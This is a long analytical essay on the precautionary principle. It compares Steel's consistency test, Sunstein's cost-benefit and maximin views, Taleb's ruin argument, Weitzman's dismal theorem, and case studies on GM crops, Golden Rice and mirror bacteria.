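Some defenders of the precautionary principle say that Sunstein attacked a caricature of it. They point out that most versions apply only to serious dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. These points are fair, but limiting the principle to serious dangers doesn't settle which danger to guard against when both are serious, as with deaths from well water and deaths from tap water.

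Others would ignore any risk that falls below a fixed standard of evidence. Steel answers that the contradiction returns as soon as the risks on both sides meet the standard. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests judging a precaution only against the danger it targets. When doctors give a surgical patient antibiotics, for example, the targeted danger is infection, so the spread of resistant bacteria is not counted. Steel sees no justification for leaving out a plausible and significant harm. He is surely right, since Sunstein was objecting to this narrow focus.

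Another reply is that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. This would favor precaution if harm came only from companies. But regulation is a government action, as Steel notes, so a government whose regulation hurts people has harmed them too.

Steel's own answer is to say exactly what makes a precaution proportionate. In his account, every version of the principle has three adjustable parts: the harm that triggers it, the evidence it requires, and the precaution it recommends. The precaution then has to pass two tests:

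- **Consistency:** the version that recommends the precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass the first test, officials should prefer the less costly.

To choose a version of the precautionary principle, officials first decide how much safety they want and count any failure to reach it as harm. They then require the least evidence they can without making the principle contradict itself. Throughout, they must avoid rules that let scientific uncertainty justify inaction.

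Steel applies the consistency test to climate change, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He calls the potential effects of climate change catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050, which he doesn't consider a catastrophe. A rule that governments should restrict whatever could plausibly cause a catastrophe therefore supports the tax without also forbidding it. A pre-emptive war would be less likely to pass the test, because it could easily be a catastrophe itself.

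For arsenic, the result depends on the harm threshold, standard of evidence and precaution that officials choose. Private wells aside, if 100 deaths a year trigger action and any scientifically plausible estimate counts as evidence, the old limit is unacceptable. The new one passes, since it would cause only 29 deaths even on the pessimistic estimate. If ten deaths are enough to trigger action, both limits fail, and this version of the precautionary principle contradicts itself. Under Steel's procedure, officials would then require stronger evidence, which might exclude the disputed deaths from lost income but not the deaths from arsenic, or might exclude both. If the wells were the problem, officials could instead change the precaution, testing private wells as well as lowering the limit.

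So Steel avoids the paralysis, but only once somebody has decided how many deaths are too many and what counts as evidence. Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, finds the solution convincing but says people can't use it as a decision rule without making value judgments. According to the Notre Dame review, Steel never defines "catastrophe", so officials have no way to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. The review also raises the problem of double counting. If scientists lean towards caution when they assess a new crop, and regulators then apply a precautionary rule to their report, the same possible harm counts at least twice.

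### Is it cost-benefit analysis under another name?

In a cost-benefit analysis, officials weight each gain and loss by its probability and choose the policy with the largest net benefit. A precautionary principle that tells them to consider costs, prefer cheap measures and respond to evidence can look like the same method under a different name. The European Commission calls for examining costs and benefits, although it gives health more weight than economic considerations. Sachs would accept a cost-benefit test even within the strong principle, provided the company bears the burden of proof.

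When regulators have good figures, they have little reason to use anything else. If they knew how many deaths each arsenic limit would lead to, including deaths from wells and lost income, they could compare the totals and ask what the difference was worth.

The methods differ when figures are missing. An official who lacks the probabilities she needs can treat every outcome as equally likely, but then she is inventing the numbers. She can also leave the unmeasured harm out of the calculation, which amounts to assuming that it is zero. Steel's approach lets her restrict an activity because there is a plausible way for it to cause grave harm, while someone investigates further.

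Cost-benefit analysis also handles costs better, because a large enough cost will always outweigh a small enough chance of harm. Under Steel's consistency test, a cost can rule out a precaution only if it might amount to the kind of harm that triggered the precaution. Smaller costs only help officials choose between precautions. Under one of Steel's favored wordings, which Boyer quotes, officials need only a scientifically plausible mechanism leading to catastrophe. The verdict on a carbon tax would then be the same whether the chance of catastrophe was one in five or one in five million. Steel could demand more evidence, but under his procedure officials should demand as little as they consistently can. Ignoring such a difference when the odds are known is one of the marks of safetyism.

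The repaired principle is therefore most useful early on, when a serious harm is plausible, reliable numbers are scarce, and a company could produce them. Officials restrict the activity for now by default, and the people who want to go ahead have to do the research. The danger is that the restriction could become permanent. The Commission would keep a measure in place for as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk seems too high, even if nobody is studying the activity. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health sensibly requires a country that restricts something on insufficient evidence to look for the missing information and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

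## The case for weighing both kinds of error

Officials who review a restriction have to decide how much evidence would justify keeping it. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues against the strong precautionary principle and then proposes his own ways to answer that question. He and others who want to weigh both kinds of error treat caution as a matter of degree, rather than as a virtue or a vice. They think the right amount depends on how likely a danger is, how bad it would be, and what people lose by avoiding it.

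Governments already take more precaution against some dangers than others, so it makes little sense to call a whole country cautious or reckless. Sunstein points out that Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been stricter about the risk of mad cow disease in beef and donated blood. American rules on workplace hazards were tougher than Sweden's in the 1960s and 1970s.

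### Risks on both sides

Graham and Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* (1995) collects cases in which a measure against one danger made another worse. For example, controls on air pollution produced hazardous solid waste, and bans on dangerous chemicals led to the use of riskier substitutes. Graham and Wiener use "target risk" for the danger that officials set out to reduce and "countervailing risk" for a danger that their measure adds. A "risk-risk trade-off" occurs when reducing one raises the other.

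Countervailing risks are easy to miss when they fall on someone else. *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (2017) retells one of the book's examples, in which the United States stopped logging large areas of the Pacific Northwest to protect the spotted owl. Buyers then imported wood fiber from less sustainable sources, such as Siberia and Brazilian eucalyptus plantations. Graham and Wiener sort such cases by the kind of harm and by who suffers it:

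| | The same population suffers | Another population suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset: a new pesticide causes the same cancer in the same farmworkers as the old one | Risk transfer: loggers leave one forest and cut down another |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution: a painkiller cures a headache but makes the stomach bleed | Risk transformation: filters clean a city's air and leave toxic waste near a village |

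A measure can be worth taking even if it creates a countervailing risk. The waste from smoke filters, for example, may harm far fewer people than the smoke did. Officials have to compare the sizes of the two risks, so they need a way to decide how likely a harm must be to justify a ban.

### How likely is likely enough?

Suppose officials can either allow a technology or ban it. Let p be the chance that it is harmful, H the net harm if it is, and B the benefit if it is safe. If they allow it, the expected benefit is (1 − p) × B and the expected harm is p × H. If they ban it, and the ban fully works, people get neither. So the ban is better when

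p × H > (1 − p) × B

Adding p × B to both sides gives p × (B + H) > B, and therefore

p > B / (B + H)

With B = 10 and H = 1,000, the threshold is 10 / 1,010, or about 1 percent. Officials who put the chance of harm at 2 percent should therefore ban the technology, even though it is very probably safe. If they banned fifty such technologies, they would expect to lose 49 useful ones, worth 490 in total, and to prevent one harm of 1,000.

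The ban itself may cause harm, perhaps because people turn to a worse substitute. If that harm is 5, people suffer it whether or not the technology is dangerous, so the threshold rises to (10 + 5) / 1,010, or about 1.5 percent. A ban may also be only partly effective. If everyone loses the benefit but half the harm still happens, the ban prevents only 500, and the threshold is 10 / 510, or about 2 percent, before counting any harm from the ban itself.

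The threshold changes much more with the size of the harm:

| Harm if dangerous (H), with B = 10 | Threshold for a ban with no side effects | Threshold if the ban does harm of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 75% |
| 100 | 9% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0015% |

These figures count against both positions. On a strict reading of Thierer's conditions, governments should take precautions only against highly probable harms, however large the harm. But allowing the technology with H = 1,000 at an even chance of harm would lose 495 on average. People who would restrict anything that might conceivably be dangerous are effectively using a threshold of zero. For a harm of limited size, that is right only if the technology is useless and banning it has no drawbacks.

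### When the odds are a guess

Often nobody knows p. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) sees no basis for choosing among 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent as the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921.

Officials can sometimes decide without knowing which estimate is right. If the threshold for restricting a technology is 1 percent and every credible estimate lies between 2 and 30 percent, they should restrict it. Sunstein recommends a version of this called break-even analysis. He imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall, but the rule is worth having because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, he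 would not ban a technology that costs society $500 million and brings benefits of at least $600 million.

The decision is harder when the range of estimates includes the threshold. Suppose one expert puts p at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 10 percent. An official who thinks they are equally likely to be right should use the average, about 5 percent, and ban the technology. If she gives the more worried expert only a one-in-twenty chance of being right, the average falls to about 0.6 percent, and she should allow it. When the possible harm is large, the decision depends mostly on how much she trusts the most worried credible expert.

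She may refuse to estimate that too. The Center for Progressive Reform suggests several methods for such cases, including α-maxmin, which gives the worst outcome a weight of α and the best outcome a weight of 1 − α. In the choice above, it favors a ban when α is greater than B / (B + H), the same threshold as before. But α reflects how pessimistic she chooses to be, whereas p was meant to describe the world, so two officials with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake.

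### Sunstein's own rules

Sunstein would give officials more options than allowing or banning something, and would match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2005) also accepts margins of safety for risks that are serious but not catastrophic. America's Clean Air Act, for instance, requires air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety". A margin can be small, to guard against likely errors, or large enough to guard against the worst case. But Sunstein warns that adding one margin to another can make people less safe by leading them to switch to more dangerous products. The choice of margin has to take into account its drawbacks as well as the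 protection it provides.

Sunstein's rule for catastrophes is stricter. Under his Anti-Catastrophe Principle, officials who face a possible catastrophe and can't assign probabilities may do best to follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) adds two reasons for precaution that apply even when the probabilities are known. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a truly catastrophic outcome is, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future.

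Maximin would be a terrible rule if followed everywhere. Sunstein imagines a technology that might either bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, with no way to tell which is likelier. Maximin would require banning it to avoid the possible $10 million loss. A society that spent whatever it took to remove every catastrophic hazard of unknown probability might also have nothing left to spend on lesser dangers that were 90 percent likely.

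Sunstein therefore asks how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and what people give up by avoiding it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin only where people care little about the gains they forgo. Sunstein replies that this makes the rule almost trivial, since anyone would pay a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe, and that real precautions usually cost a great deal. He would still use maximin if it meant giving up some benefits, but not extremely large ones. He also says two of the standard cases for maximin, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look "badly out of date". People who say they can't judge a probability may just not have learned enough yet.

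Even so, Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, ends up quite close to its defenders. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, the odds are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If the measures turn out to be excessive, he says, "well, so be it". He differs from Steel mainly in letting a large lost benefit count against a precaution even if losing it would not be a catastrophe, which brings back the problem of measuring the benefit.

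### What the sums leave out

Mandel and Gathii (2006) review Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* in *Cost-Benefit Analysis versus the Precautionary Principle*, published in the University of Illinois Law Review. They agree that his criticism of the precautionary principle has merit but think his replacement falls short. In their view, it doesn't solve the problems of cost-benefit analysis, implement the public deliberation he favors, or bring social values into decisions about threats. They would rather rethink the precautionary principle to withstand his criticism.

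A familiar problem with cost-benefit analysis is that benefits and harms have to be in the same units. The value of a statistical life converts small risks of death into money, but this works much less well for different kinds of loss, such as the extinction of a species. Sunstein concedes that officials may be unable to say how much worse a catastrophic pandemic would be than the huge expense of controlling it. But any budget for pandemic control implies some comparison, even if officials refuse to make one explicitly. They can at least compare deaths with deaths and money with money before deciding how to trade one for the other.

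Totals also don't show who gains and who loses. If a factory provides benefits worth 10 to its customers and does harm worth 9 to its neighbors, it passes the test, although the neighbors never agreed to be harmed for the sake of other people's goods. Officials can publish the gains and losses for each group and require the factory to compensate its neighbors. If nobody pays the compensation, the neighbors are still worse off, even if the customers could have afforded it.

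A guess can also look like a measurement when an agency prints it in a table. Agencies often avoid this by giving no number. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* cites a White House report on 30 major US rules reviewed in fiscal 2023, of which 36.7 percent did not quantify either costs or benefits. The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argue that such gaps may lead to too much regulation as well as too little. Agencies could better avoid false precision by publishing the threshold, which they can calculate from B and H without guessing p. Everyone else could then see how likely the harm would have to be and debate whether it is that likely.

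Many critics distrust the people who do the calculating. Esty, in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, reports that the Clinton administration's head of the EPA removed risk from the agency's guiding principles, reportedly at the request of environmental leaders. Environmentalists believed that risk analysis held regulation back. They had some grounds for suspicion. Farber, reviewing a book by Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore, finds convincing support for the claim that opponents of regulation have used cost-benefit analysis to disguise ideological attacks. Revesz and Livermore still want to reform the method, not abandon it, which is sensible because officials don't become less biased when they stop publishing their reasoning.

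Sunstein hopes that careful analysis will correct the public's selective fears. Clarke (2010), in *Cognitive bias and the precautionary principle*, criticizes how much of Sunstein's argument rests on bias. Presumably the experts who write cost-benefit analyses can overlook risks too. And some disagreements about risk are not errors. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, observe that when governments regulate a risk, they also endorse one side's cultural values, which expert analysis leaves out. They grant that leaving these values out may be the best defense of Sunstein's program, because it keeps a divisive fight out of the law, but they would prefer rational procedures that also respect people's different worldviews.

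### Safety as a product of progress

In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, Jason Crawford, who writes in favor of technological progress, rejects the choice between a technology as it stands and no technology. He regards safety as one of the achievements of progress, like wealth. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals, and many X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation because they worked without shielding. People learned from such disasters and fixed the causes. Crawford calls this a reliable path to safety, except that "people had to die" first.

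Like Wildavsky, he credits progress with making people safer, but he welcomes the trend towards testing products before they go on sale. As older dangers have receded, people have come to expect new technologies to be as safe as the rest of their lives, and he thinks this is rational. He also thinks concern for safety has become an obsession that has stunted nuclear power and delayed lifesaving treatments. He proposes identifying a technology's risks early and working to solve them, without dismissing them or stopping development.

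The earlier example shows why this can beat both a ban and a free-for-all. Suppose p is 2 percent, B is 10 and H is 1,000. Allowing the technology as it stands loses about 10 on average, and a ban that fully works gains nothing. If safeguards costing 2 would cut p to 0.2 percent, allowing the technology with safeguards gains about 6:

(0.998 × 10) − (0.002 × 1,000) − 2 ≈ 6

An official who compared only the ban and the unmodified technology would have chosen the ban and missed the best option.

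Crawford is right that "safety or progress" is often a false choice, but the example works only because somebody knows how to build the safeguards and can make developers use them. If nobody can do both yet, officials still have to decide whether to let people go ahead in the meantime. In *Draft for comment*, an essay on the philosophy of safety, Crawford accepts that future technologies may threaten the human race, and calls such risks the best argument against "a naive or heedless approach to progress".

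### Where weighing works

Weighing both kinds of error works best for decisions that officials make many times, with good records and limited losses, such as approving food additives or setting speed limits. Some of these decisions will turn out badly, but the gains from the others can make up for the losses. This approach also works for a new technology if all credible estimates fall on the same side of the threshold.

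It helps much less when the estimates lie on both sides, or when people disagree about what counts as a loss. The earlier example of fifty bans also depends on society surviving each decision to make the next. If a single mistake could end the series, later gains can't make up for it. If H has no limit, the threshold falls to zero, so any chance of harm would justify a ban, unless the ban could also cause an unlimited loss.

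## When the worst outcome cannot be undone

Probability theorists call a loss "ruin" when it leaves no chance to recover or learn. A gambler who loses half his money can still win it back, but not if he loses all of it, because he has nothing left to bet. Some writers think that when a whole society faces ruin, it should put safety first even if the danger is unlikely.

### How small chances add up

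The best-known version of this argument comes from the former trader Nassim Taleb and four co-authors in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They point out that a small risk of ruin can look reasonable if people take it only once. But the same reasoning justifies taking it again, and people who keep taking it will eventually lose everything.

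Let p be the chance of ruin each time. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n separate exposures is (1 − p)^n. So the chance of ruin somewhere along the way is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1 percent, the total grows like this:

| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Taleb and his co-authors conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. The formula doesn't fully support this, because it assumes that p stays the same and that each exposure is a separate gamble. If the risk starts at 0.1 percent and people learn enough to halve it after each exposure, the total never reaches 0.2 percent. Many exposures can also amount to a single gamble. If there is a 0.1 percent chance that a whole class of technology is ruinous, and otherwise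 all of it is safe, using it a thousand times is hardly more dangerous than using it once. The formula's result is most worrying for cases like a laboratory that handles a dangerous germ year after year, with a new chance of a leak each time.

The group's argument about track records is stronger. If each exposure carries a 0.1 percent risk of harm, people still have a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand exposures unharmed, so a long period without harm is weak evidence that the risk is much smaller than that.

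They also argue from the size of the harm, which they measure by how much is destroyed and for how long. Because ruin lasts forever, they count its harm as infinite, so no benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But a ban nearly always carries some chance of ruin too, so the same reasoning would rule out the ban. (Humanity wouldn't last forever anyway, so extinction would take away a very long future rather than an infinite one.) It makes more sense to compare how likely ruin is under each option.

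### Harm that stays put and harm that spreads

Taleb's group would apply its rule to very few dangers. It distinguishes "local" harm, which stays in one place, from "systemic" harm, which can spread through a whole system, and it wants ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm. A pedestrian who steps in front of a car may die, but the harm is local because her mistake doesn't make other pedestrians do the same. A new disease can do systemic harm because each case can cause more cases.

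The two kinds of harm also tend to follow different statistics. No adult weighs as much as ten average adults, so one person hardly affects the total weight of a crowd, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined. Statisticians say weight has a "thin tail", because extreme values quickly become almost impossible, while wealth has a "fat tail". The total harm from independent accidents has a thin tail, and past records are a good guide to it. When one failure can set off others, a single event may do more damage than all the earlier ones combined. Before the 2008 financial crash, for example, banks had become increasingly dependent on each other, and data from decades of calm gave no sign of the danger.

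This distinction is useful because researchers can often work out whether a harm could spread by looking at what is connected to what, even if they don't know how likely the harm is. Taleb and colleagues therefore leave vaccination out of their rule. They would also judge small amounts of nuclear power by costs and benefits, since scientists have studied the risks at length and the damage is far from global. They compare people who mistake local harm for ruin to a patient who has dangerous surgery to remove a benign growth. Even when the threat of ruin is real, they would rather stop the activity, or put up barriers that keep failures local, than add a new intervention with its own risks.

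If climate models are unreliable, climate change could turn out much worse or much better than they predict. When ruin is possible, the bad surprises matter more, so distrust of the models is a reason to do more about climate change, although people who distrust them often take it as a reason to do less.

### Gardiner's four conditions

Stephen Gardiner came to a similarly narrow rule in 2006 by asking when maximin, the rule of choosing the least bad worst case, makes sense. He took three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and added a fourth:

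1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. People care little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that people cannot accept.
4. The threats are realistic.

Suppose a friend offers you wild mushrooms that he can't identify, and you have bread and cheese at home. You don't know the odds of poisoning, you care little about having a tastier dinner, death is unacceptable, and people do die from eating wild mushrooms. These four conditions together justify caution, so you eat the bread and cheese. If you were starving and had no other food, the second condition would fail, because refusing the mushrooms would no longer guarantee you anything worth having.

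Sunstein's objection that the conditions are trivial has some merit, since people would refuse the mushrooms without a philosophical argument. The conditions are still useful because they require even the worst outcome of the cautious option to be acceptable. Banning a new vaccine during a deadly epidemic fails that test, even if the vaccine might be dangerous.

The first condition is harder to defend. If you knew that one mushroom in six was deadly, you would have at least as much reason to refuse as if you didn't know the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that precaution is better justified by risk-avoidance, which gives bad outcomes extra weight, than by a dislike of unknown odds. Risk-avoidance also allows rules that pay more attention to the worst case without ignoring other outcomes.

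Others doubt that Gardiner has found the core of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) describes several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that they fit our intuitions better than his principle does and can't be ranked from weak to strong. A captain who steers well clear of rocks is being careful, but she isn't following maximin, which might keep her in port.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

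The economist Martin Weitzman also reached an infinite expected loss, but he started from the standard economics of risk. Usually the expected loss is finite, because the probabilities shrink faster than the losses grow. But suppose a disaster of size 10 has one chance in 10, a disaster of size 100 has one chance in 100, and so on. Each one adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If a tenfold increase in size instead made a disaster a thousand times less likely, the total would stay below 1.1.

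Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gives a reason to fear that climate change resembles the first case. His argument has three steps:

1. Scientists have to estimate how widely the outcomes might vary from a limited number of past observations, and extreme outcomes are rare or missing in the data.
2. Even if the true distribution is a thin-tailed bell curve, allowing for errors in that estimate produces a curve with a fat tail. With only ten observations, an outcome five standard deviations above the average becomes more than a thousand times as likely as the bell curve suggests.
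3. As a disaster gets worse, people's need for whatever they have left grows faster than the probability shrinks.

In Weitzman's theorem, the expected value of setting aside a little more consumption for the future has no limit. Weitzman didn't take this result literally. Doing so would justify almost any sacrifice today. He asked whether such a principle would "freeze all progress", and said he did not know the full answer.

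William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, thought the dismal theorem applied less widely than Weitzman suggested. He called its conditions limited in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and examined them in detail in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One condition is that people's dread of losing all their consumption has no limit. Such people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in a number with a million zeros. But real societies accept a tiny chance of disaster when preventing it would cost too much.

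The tail also has to be very fat for the expected loss to be infinite. Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe slumps were fairly common, but the worst were still too rare to meet that condition unless people were more averse to risk than they usually seem to be. He also used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C.

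The economic data are less reassuring than they look because the countries they cover could still trade with others or get help from abroad, and no such record can include a global collapse. The 12°C limit removes the infinity, but Nordhaus himself calls that limit uncomfortably high.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already accepted that economists can easily remove the infinity, for instance by putting a very large but finite value on civilization. But then the answer depends heavily on the value they choose, and nobody knows what it should be. He also doubted that people could wait and correct course later, since by his figures about a fifth of any carbon dioxide they add to the air is still there after 1,000 years. He argued that if one expert says your house needs fire insurance and an equally credible one says it doesn't, you shouldn't toss a coin, because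 one mistake would be far worse than the other.

Some of the evidence has changed since then. Weitzman roughly estimated a 5 percent chance that warming would eventually pass 10°C. Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, reports that in 2021 the UN's climate panel put the upper end of its "very likely" range for warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 5°C, although it was less sure of that limit than of the lower one. Dethier thinks the two economists never disagreed mainly about the evidence. Both thought that a collapse of civilization was very unlikely and that nobody knew how unlikely. They disagreed about whether this was a reason to leave collapse out of the calculation, as Nordhaus thought, or to include it, as Weitzman did.

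Leaving the worst case out of the analysis amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which neither Weitzman nor his critic believed. Weitzman therefore has the stronger argument, but it supports only the modest conclusion that people should pay something to make the worst case less likely if it has no known limit. His theorem doesn't determine how much they should pay.

### Genetically modified crops

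Taleb's group used its argument to call for severe limits on genetically modified (GM) crops. The group fears that modified plants will crossbreed with wild ones and that nobody could then separate them. It also worries that a single mistake could reach almost everyone through food, because by 2014 almost 90 percent of US corn and 94 percent of US soybeans were genetically modified, and many processed foods contain corn products. Traditional breeders change plants too, but gradually, and a harmful variety usually dies out where it started, whereas an engineered crop can cover whole regions within a few years.

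Critics, including Weitzman, deny that the danger from GM crops is systemic. Weitzman found GM crops much less worrying than climate change. He argued that countless genetic combinations have arisen naturally over millions of years and only the fittest have survived, so a plant altered to suit farmers is unlikely to outcompete wild plants in the wild. Engineers can also add genes that stop a crop from reproducing. He called his own reasoning loose and oversimplified, and he did not rule out a disaster.

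Taleb and colleagues answer that genes that moved between species in nature had to survive many generations of competition before they became common, whereas seed companies skip that stage. This is a fair point about planted crops, but it doesn't show that the new genes would take over forests and meadows, where nobody plants or protects them.

The bigger gap in their argument is between widespread harm and total harm. If a popular corn variety turned out to cause a slow disease, it could hurt millions of people, a terrible false negative. But farmers could stop planting it, and the survivors would know what had gone wrong. To count as ruin, the harm would have to be nearly universal and impossible to stop, and Taleb's group doesn't describe how a food crop would cause such harm. The group thinks it doesn't need to, because nobody can foresee every way a complex system can fail. But if that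 were reason enough, the same rule would forbid any new ingredient that most people eat.

Golden Rice shows the harm the rule can do. Scientists engineered the rice to contain a substance that the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children in poor countries, and supporters of the rice say that every year of delay leads to more deaths. Taleb's group replies that there are other remedies, such as adding vitamins to ordinary food, and that people should compare them carefully. That's reasonable where the other remedies reach the children who need them. The group is less reasonable when it compares using GM crops against hunger to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, because the comparison assumes that GM crops carry a risk of ruin, which is the point in dispute.

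### Mirror-image bacteria

Mirror-image bacteria fit the argument far better. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect such a bacterium until it was too late. The viruses and microscopic predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to recognize it. If so, an escaped mirror bacterium could multiply in people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

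Nobody has created mirror life yet. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says scientists might be able to do so in the next 10 to 30 years. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, reports that 38 scientists raised the alarm and that the international scientific community has taken up the subject. The synthetic biologist John Glass told Nature in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

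Agreement among scientists hasn't settled what governments should do. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes some scientists as pushing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. RAND's guide, written for officials who may be new to the idea, refers to "emerging policy discussions". Ireland warns that preventing mirror life is proving harder than people might think. One difficulty is deciding which research to restrict, because mirror molecules look harmless and could lead to better medicines, but research on them also brings scientists closer to a mirror cell.

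Gardiner's conditions hold fairly well here:

- **Probabilities:** nobody can say how likely a disaster is, and releasing a mirror bacterium to find out would be the very thing people want to avoid.
- **Gains:** chemists can make many mirror molecules without a living cell, so a ban on the organisms alone would give up little. It would give up something, since bacteria might make the molecules more cheaply.
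- **Worst outcome:** a germ that spreads through people, crops and wild plants would be unacceptable to almost anyone.
- **Realism:** the warning comes from biologists, some of whom work on building cells, and it rests on how immune systems are known to work.

Waiting also has option value, because people can still make mirror bacteria later, when they know more, but they could not retrieve bacteria that had escaped.

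This case is a problem for permissionless innovation. Thierer's list, read strictly, implies that governments should leave the research alone, because nobody can show that the harm is highly probable or immediate. Wildavsky's approach handles the case better because it makes an exception for errors that could spread through the whole system.

### Could any imagined catastrophe veto anything?

If a small chance of ruin can outweigh a large benefit, someone can always object to a new product by imagining a way it could end the world. Nordhaus made this complaint about the dismal theorem, and said that people who accepted the theorem might "dissolve in a sea of anxiety".

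Hopster notes that scholars of the precautionary principle disagree about most things but seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility for the principle to apply. Weitzman believed that only about half a dozen dangers belonged in the same class as climate change, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems. Taleb's group gives two examples of what to exclude. A monster in Loch Ness, even if it existed, could only hurt people near the loch. Scratching your nose can't plausibly set off a chain of effects that ends life on Earth, because the planet has survived trillions of disturbances of that size.

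People can imagine a disaster following from either choice. If someone imagines that a new crop will wipe out humanity, someone else can imagine that banning it will stop a young scientist from discovering how to prevent a plague. Neither story comes with any evidence, so neither is a reason to ban the crop or to allow it. A threat should count only when it has a known mechanism that makes disaster more likely under one option than the other.

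Deciding that a threat is realistic requires a rough judgment about its probability, so Gardiner's rule can't avoid probabilities. A fixed cut-off can also be misleading. Suppose officials ignore any risk of ruin below one in 50,000, and then approve a thousand experiments that each carry a risk of one in 100,000. Every experiment passes, but together they carry a risk of about 1 percent. Officials should therefore apply the cut-off to the whole series they expect to approve.

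### Deaths from delay are irreversible too

Critics of precaution are right that the possibility of irreversible harm is no reason, by itself, to favor restriction. A bad crop can kill children, but children can also die of vitamin A deficiency while regulators wait for more data. Most decisions about medicine, food and transport involve deaths on both sides, and officials can only compare how many there are likely to be.

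Ruin is a different matter, because it also kills everyone who could have learned from the mistake and everyone who might have been born later. That makes it much worse than an ordinary disaster, but it doesn't mean that the other deaths stop counting. Suppose Golden Rice would save 5,000 children a year whom no other remedy would reach. (The figure is only for illustration.) With about 8 billion people alive, the deaths on the two sides balance when the yearly chance that the rice kills everyone is

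5,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 1.6 million

If extinction would also prevent a hundred times as many future lives, the break-even risk falls to about one in 160 million. No experiment could measure a risk that small, so people have to judge it from what they know about how rice grows, spreads and affects the body. Nothing known about Golden Rice suggests a way it could kill everyone. Biologists can describe a way mirror bacteria could, and no patients are dying for lack of the bacteria.

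## Whether waiting or trying teaches more

Not making mirror bacteria keeps open the choice of whether to make them, but this is useful only if biologists learn more in the meantime. Research can uncover some dangers of a technology before anyone uses it, but others appear only through use. A government that bans a technology until it has evidence about the latter may wait forever.

### Keeping a choice open

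Two papers set out the economic case for waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop natural land that nobody could restore afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to destroy public forests to build a ring road around Paris. In both cases, planners can't get the land back once they build, so waiting keeps both options open.

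A planner who doesn't know what a forest is worth might take the average of the possible values and compare it with the value of the road. Henry proved that planners who do this take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. They overlook the chance to find out what the forest is worth and decide then. Option value is what that chance is worth to them. (Environmental economists usually say "quasi-option value", because "option value" has another meaning in their field.)

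According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. The chapter adds that few economists have measured option value in environmental decisions. In one study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, option value justified keeping more forest, but it mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. It looked far more important in a survey of 158 people about cleaner water in an Iowa lake. Researchers estimated the cost of committing at once, without another year to learn, at more than three-quarters of what people would pay for the improvement.

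### One technology, two periods

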